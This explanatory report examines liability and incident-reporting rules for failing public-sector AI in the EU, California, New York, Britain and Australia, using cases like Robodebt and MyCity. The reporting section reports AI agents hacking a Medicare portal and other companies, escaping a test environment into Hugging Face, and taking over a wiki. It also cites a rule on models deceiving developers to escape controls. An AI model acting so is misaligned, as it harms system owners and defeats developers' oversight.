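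The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the finished product or of a defective component, and the latter could include the developer of a model inside a chatbot. A firm that substantially modifies a product can also be liable as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and sometimes against a distributor that fails to identify them. If several parties are liable, the person can claim the whole sum from any one of them.

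Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible. They can also presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would have helped the Michigan claimants find out what the contractors had done. But Marta probably cannot use them, because the directive covers only three kinds of damage to individuals:

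- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

Marta has lost money without suffering any of these. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. According to the directive's introduction, such loss does not create liability by itself, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. This excludes most of what people lost through Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal.

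A claimant who developed diagnosed depression after a false accusation would have a better argument. If she proved that a software defect caused the depression, she could claim for treatment and lost earnings, but not for the missing benefit itself. She might still struggle to sue a public body that built its own system, because the directive covers products supplied or put into service in the course of commercial activity.

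Wrong advice that leads to physical injury looks more like a product liability case, but the directive's introduction distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for printing a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI company could compare its chatbot's answer to that article. The user could reply that the newspaper published one faulty text, whereas a chatbot that repeatedly produces dangerous answers is faulty software. The user has the better argument because a chatbot's main function is to generate answers, but the Court has not settled the point.

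### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law that might have helped people like Marta, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, where the injured person must show that someone breached a duty. It would have covered any damage that people could claim for under national law, which could have included financial loss and discrimination.

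Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company or public body to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If Marta showed that the city had neglected a relevant duty, that this had probably influenced the score and that the score had led to her loss, the court could have presumed the connection between the city's fault and the score. The city could have tried to disprove that connection. The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation, so Marta would still have needed a claim under national law.

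The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new product liability rules. It did for physical injuries, but product liability does not cover a wrongly stopped benefit, and the AI Act does not compensate anyone. Benefit claimants lost the most from the withdrawal, because one of their main obstacles was proving what happened inside a system.

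### Model contract clauses for public buyers

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A group of public procurement specialists, supported by the Commission, has written model clauses for public bodies that buy AI and updated them in March 2025. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and public bodies can adapt them to a particular purchase.

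In the high-risk version, the supplier promises to manage risks, check its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet agreed standards of accuracy. It must also help the public body explain individual results and let it audit the supplier's compliance. Marta's city could use these clauses to find out why the software gave her a high score and to require the supplier to correct the fault. The clauses can also apply to software outside the AI Act if the city writes them into the contract, so they could have covered a system as simple as Robodebt.

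This applies Santoro's advice to settle safeguards before awarding the contract. Even before the award, a small town may have little leverage over a large technology company, and a town that signs good clauses still needs staff who can judge the supplier's answers.

The clauses leave liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer has to negotiate separately whether the supplier will reimburse it for compensation, and up to what amount. Marta is not a party to the contract and usually could not enforce it. The contract could still help her if the city agreed in it to compensate claimants promptly and recover the money from the supplier afterwards, but the model clauses do not require this.

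## Incident reporting: who has to tell whom when a public system fails

From December 2027, EU law will require a city like Marta's to tell both the software company and a regulator when a high-risk benefit system causes serious harm. The company will also have to file its own report. Few public bodies outside the EU have such a duty. California and New York have passed reporting laws, but these apply only to developers of the most advanced models and cover few harms less serious than death, injury or catastrophe.

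### What a report is for

An incident report is a notice to a regulator or developer that an AI system has caused harm, or nearly did. Its most urgent purpose is to alert someone who can stop the fault. It can also warn others who use the same model, and regulators can look for patterns in the reports that build up over the years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, compares AI incident reporting with the schemes that collect reports of car defects and workplace hazards. Some of those schemes accept anonymous or confidential reports, so that people have less to fear from coming forward.

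Incident reporting is harder when a public agency sits between the developer and citizens. The agency receives the complaints and appeals, so it sees the harm. The developer knows how the model behaves in tests, what changed in the last update and who else uses it. With GOV.UK Chat, for example, only the government can read the conversations, so Anthropic may never hear of a complaint.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model. Software alone cannot fill the gap. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A benefit claimant will probably find it harder than a cloud customer to reach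 the right engineer.

### A warning in a public inbox

A recent Australian case shows how slowly a warning can travel even when nobody disputes the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, hacks into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia |
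| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or other personal information.

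The agent targeted the portal, which was not a service built on OpenAI's model, so there was no contract that might have named a contact on each side. But the information was split in much the same way. Services Australia owned the server and had not noticed the intrusion, while OpenAI had the logs and took 83 days to tell the agency. In another case, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

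### The rules in Europe, California and New York

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act that March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect the same day.

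| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Regulator in the country where it happened | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruption |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | The provider first, then the regulator | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Without undue delay |
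| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European trigger is the broader of the two. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for benefit claimants because it includes discrimination.

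Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the report also starts an investigation. The provider must assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator has seven days to act. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the regulator must also inform the national bodies that protect them. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it will probably not affect benefit software until the high-risk rules start.

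California's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York has adopted, covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

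Only the deception category can require a report before anyone is harmed. Fischer and Presta find that none of this year's known cases of agents breaking out and hacking has clearly met the definition. On that reading, a Californian company's agent could hack a foreign government's health portal, and it would be unclear whether the company had to report it to California.

The European threshold is also uncertain. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that similar incidents may fall outside the rule in future.

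OpenAI also reported an episode in which its agents took over a little-used German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit that event into the definition. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. The Commission therefore cannot yet rely on companies' reports for the number of incidents.

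Hennis points out that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act does not mention near misses. They must track these events but need not report them. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise silence.

### Public bodies in Britain, Australia and the United States

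None of these three countries appears to have a general law that requires a public body to tell a regulator, or the developer, when its AI system gives people wrong decisions or advice. Each has reporting duties for data breaches or security incidents. A British agency that leaks claimants' bank details normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, and a US federal agency must notify Congress of a major security incident within seven days. But a benefit system can send thousands of false debt notices without a data breach or security incident.

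Britain's transparency records and the US rules on high-impact AI come closer to incident reporting. A US agency can report bad outputs to a language model's supplier, but the rules don't require the agency or the supplier to warn other agencies that use the model.

Australia is likely to act first, because of the Medicare breach. In November 2026, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is that it explore legal protection for people who disclose incidents and near misses. The review creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator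 that can impose large penalties.

The reporting obligations under consideration fall on AI companies. Unless the bill goes further, OpenAI would have to report another intrusion into Services Australia, but the agency would not have to report a failure of its own like Robodebt.

### Three failures under these rules

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country wrongly bills 50,000 people using a model it bought to estimate undeclared income. In another country, a city's chatbot tells landlords and employers they may do things the law forbids. In a third case, an update to a popular model makes it drop exceptions when summarising long rules, so official chatbots in several countries start giving wrong answers about benefits.

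| Failure | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Article 55 (most capable models) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful mass debt | Probably reportable if it breaches EU rights law | Only if such a model was involved | Not reportable |
| Chatbot's illegal advice | Usually not reportable | Only if the advice led to serious harm | Not reportable |
| Flaw shared by several governments | Only where an agency uses the model in a high-risk system | Only once it leads to serious harm | Not reportable without catastrophe, death or injury |

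The mass debt case is the most likely to lead to a report. If the agency sent the bills without any real human decision, it may have broken the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and such a breach can count as a serious incident. Discrimination, as in the Dutch case, can also count. If the estimates were simply wrong, a report would be required only if losing money counts as "serious harm to property", which is unclear. Robodebt itself would almost certainly not have had to be reported, because its arithmetic was not AI under the Act.

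A public system's failure may fall outside California's SB 53 because of the kind of harm as well as its size. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A scheme the size of Robodebt might reach the financial threshold. But the law also limits catastrophic risks to particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without human oversight, and a government department misreading its own benefits law is a different kind of danger.

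New York City's MyCity chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips. Such advice would probably go unreported everywhere. A chatbot that explains general rules is usually not high-risk in the EU, and until somebody acts on its answer there has been only a near miss. MyCity ran on OpenAI's models, but New York State's new law would not have required OpenAI to report the advice. The city would have had no duty either, since the law applies to developers. In the EU, a landlord who followed a chatbot's advice and rejected tenants because of their ethnic origin could breach equality law. Even then, the model's developer could report the breach only after finding out about it, and a rejected tenant would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

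The most serious gap appears when several governments' systems share a flaw. Each agency would receive a few dozen complaints, adjust its own instructions and have no reason to ask whether other governments had the same trouble. If one EU agency filed a report, its national regulator would have to pass it to the Commission, which could compare it with others. Agencies in Britain and the United States would find out only if the developer chose to tell them.

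The developer is best placed to recognise the pattern, but the rules give it little reason to look. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the agreement behind New York's law, under which a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated firm has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. That is fair to a developer that cannot see a contractor's changes, but it leaves nobody responsible for finding the missing information.

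An agency cannot count on learning from other people's incident reports either. California exempts them from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state shares them with legislators and the governor, though companies' trade secrets may be redacted. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish a report on the incidents it is told about, but this may be too general to help an agency decide whether to switch off a chatbot.

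### How faults in public systems usually come out

None of the failures in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan or New York City became public through an incident report of this kind. Tribunal members rejected Robodebt's averaging in individual cases. Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few MPs exposed the Dutch scandal. Claimants' lawyers and auditors uncovered the faults in MiDAS, and reporters found MyCity's errors by asking it questions. In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers had also raised objections that their superiors did not act on.

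Unlike a regulator that waits for a company's report, these people could see the letters, debts and answers without the supplier's permission. But they had no power to stop the systems, so Robodebt and the MyCity chatbot both continued long after the first criticism.

A legal duty to report would add a deadline and an outside recipient, but it would often depend on the same officials who had ignored the earlier warnings. A reporting form probably would not have led Serena Wilson to disclose the legal advice she withheld from the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The duty would work better if others could trigger it too. A tribunal that twice rejects the same method could send its rulings to the regulator, and a caseworker could report a fault without going through her manager. California already accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, so a caseworker there could not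 use that channel to report a wrongly stopped benefit.

### What the voluntary databases miss

Without wider reporting duties, volunteers and international organisations do most of the recording. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches news reports. The monitor lists events that led to harm as incidents and events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards.

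Both databases depend heavily on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An error in a small Maltese agency's software is therefore much less likely to appear than one in ChatGPT. The study also linked each incident to the system's provider and deployer, but not to suppliers of components such as the general-purpose model inside it. Including those suppliers did not change the study's results, but for a government chatbot the omitted supplier is often the model's developer.

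Nobody knows what share of all incidents the databases contain, because nobody has a full count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that harms go unreported so often that even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. A minimum is useful for showing that a problem exists, but much less useful for comparing one agency's software with another's, since the agency with more journalists watching it will look worse.

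There is not even an agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many people and deployments, is one incident or many. Robodebt could be one entry or hundreds of thousands. If a database counts it once, it looks no bigger than one passenger's dispute with Air Canada, unless the entry also records how many people it affected.

### Would wider duties bury regulators in trivial reports?

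*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to every type of incident. The obvious objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. If GOV.UK Chat took over half the tax authority's calls, a duty to report each faulty answer could generate around 1.8 million reports a year from that chatbot alone, many about harmless omissions. Officials would report everything to protect themselves, and a report about a dangerous fault could sit unread for weeks. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff must check large numbers of automated alerts and more sensitive monitoring adds to their work.

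The objection is right about individual answers, but a sensible duty would apply to faults. An agency could file one report on an error that produced many wrong answers, state how many people it may have affected and update the number later. The public health proposal also suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and common categories so that regulators can sort reports quickly. Less serious faults could go into a log that the regulator inspects from time to time, much as the EU's code of practice has developers track near misses without reporting each one.

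Some small agencies would still report late or describe the fault wrongly, because they have few people who can tell a flaw in a model from a badly written web page. Regulators would need staff to read the reports, and someone would have to pass the useful ones to other agencies that use the same model. But for public systems, the present shortage of reports is a bigger problem than any likely excess. A government could start by requiring reports only in narrow cases, such as when an agency corrects more than 100 decisions for the same reason, or a tribunal rejects the same method twice. Under that rule, Human Services would have had to report income averaging after the tribunal ruled against the method a second time, while the scheme's letters were still going out.
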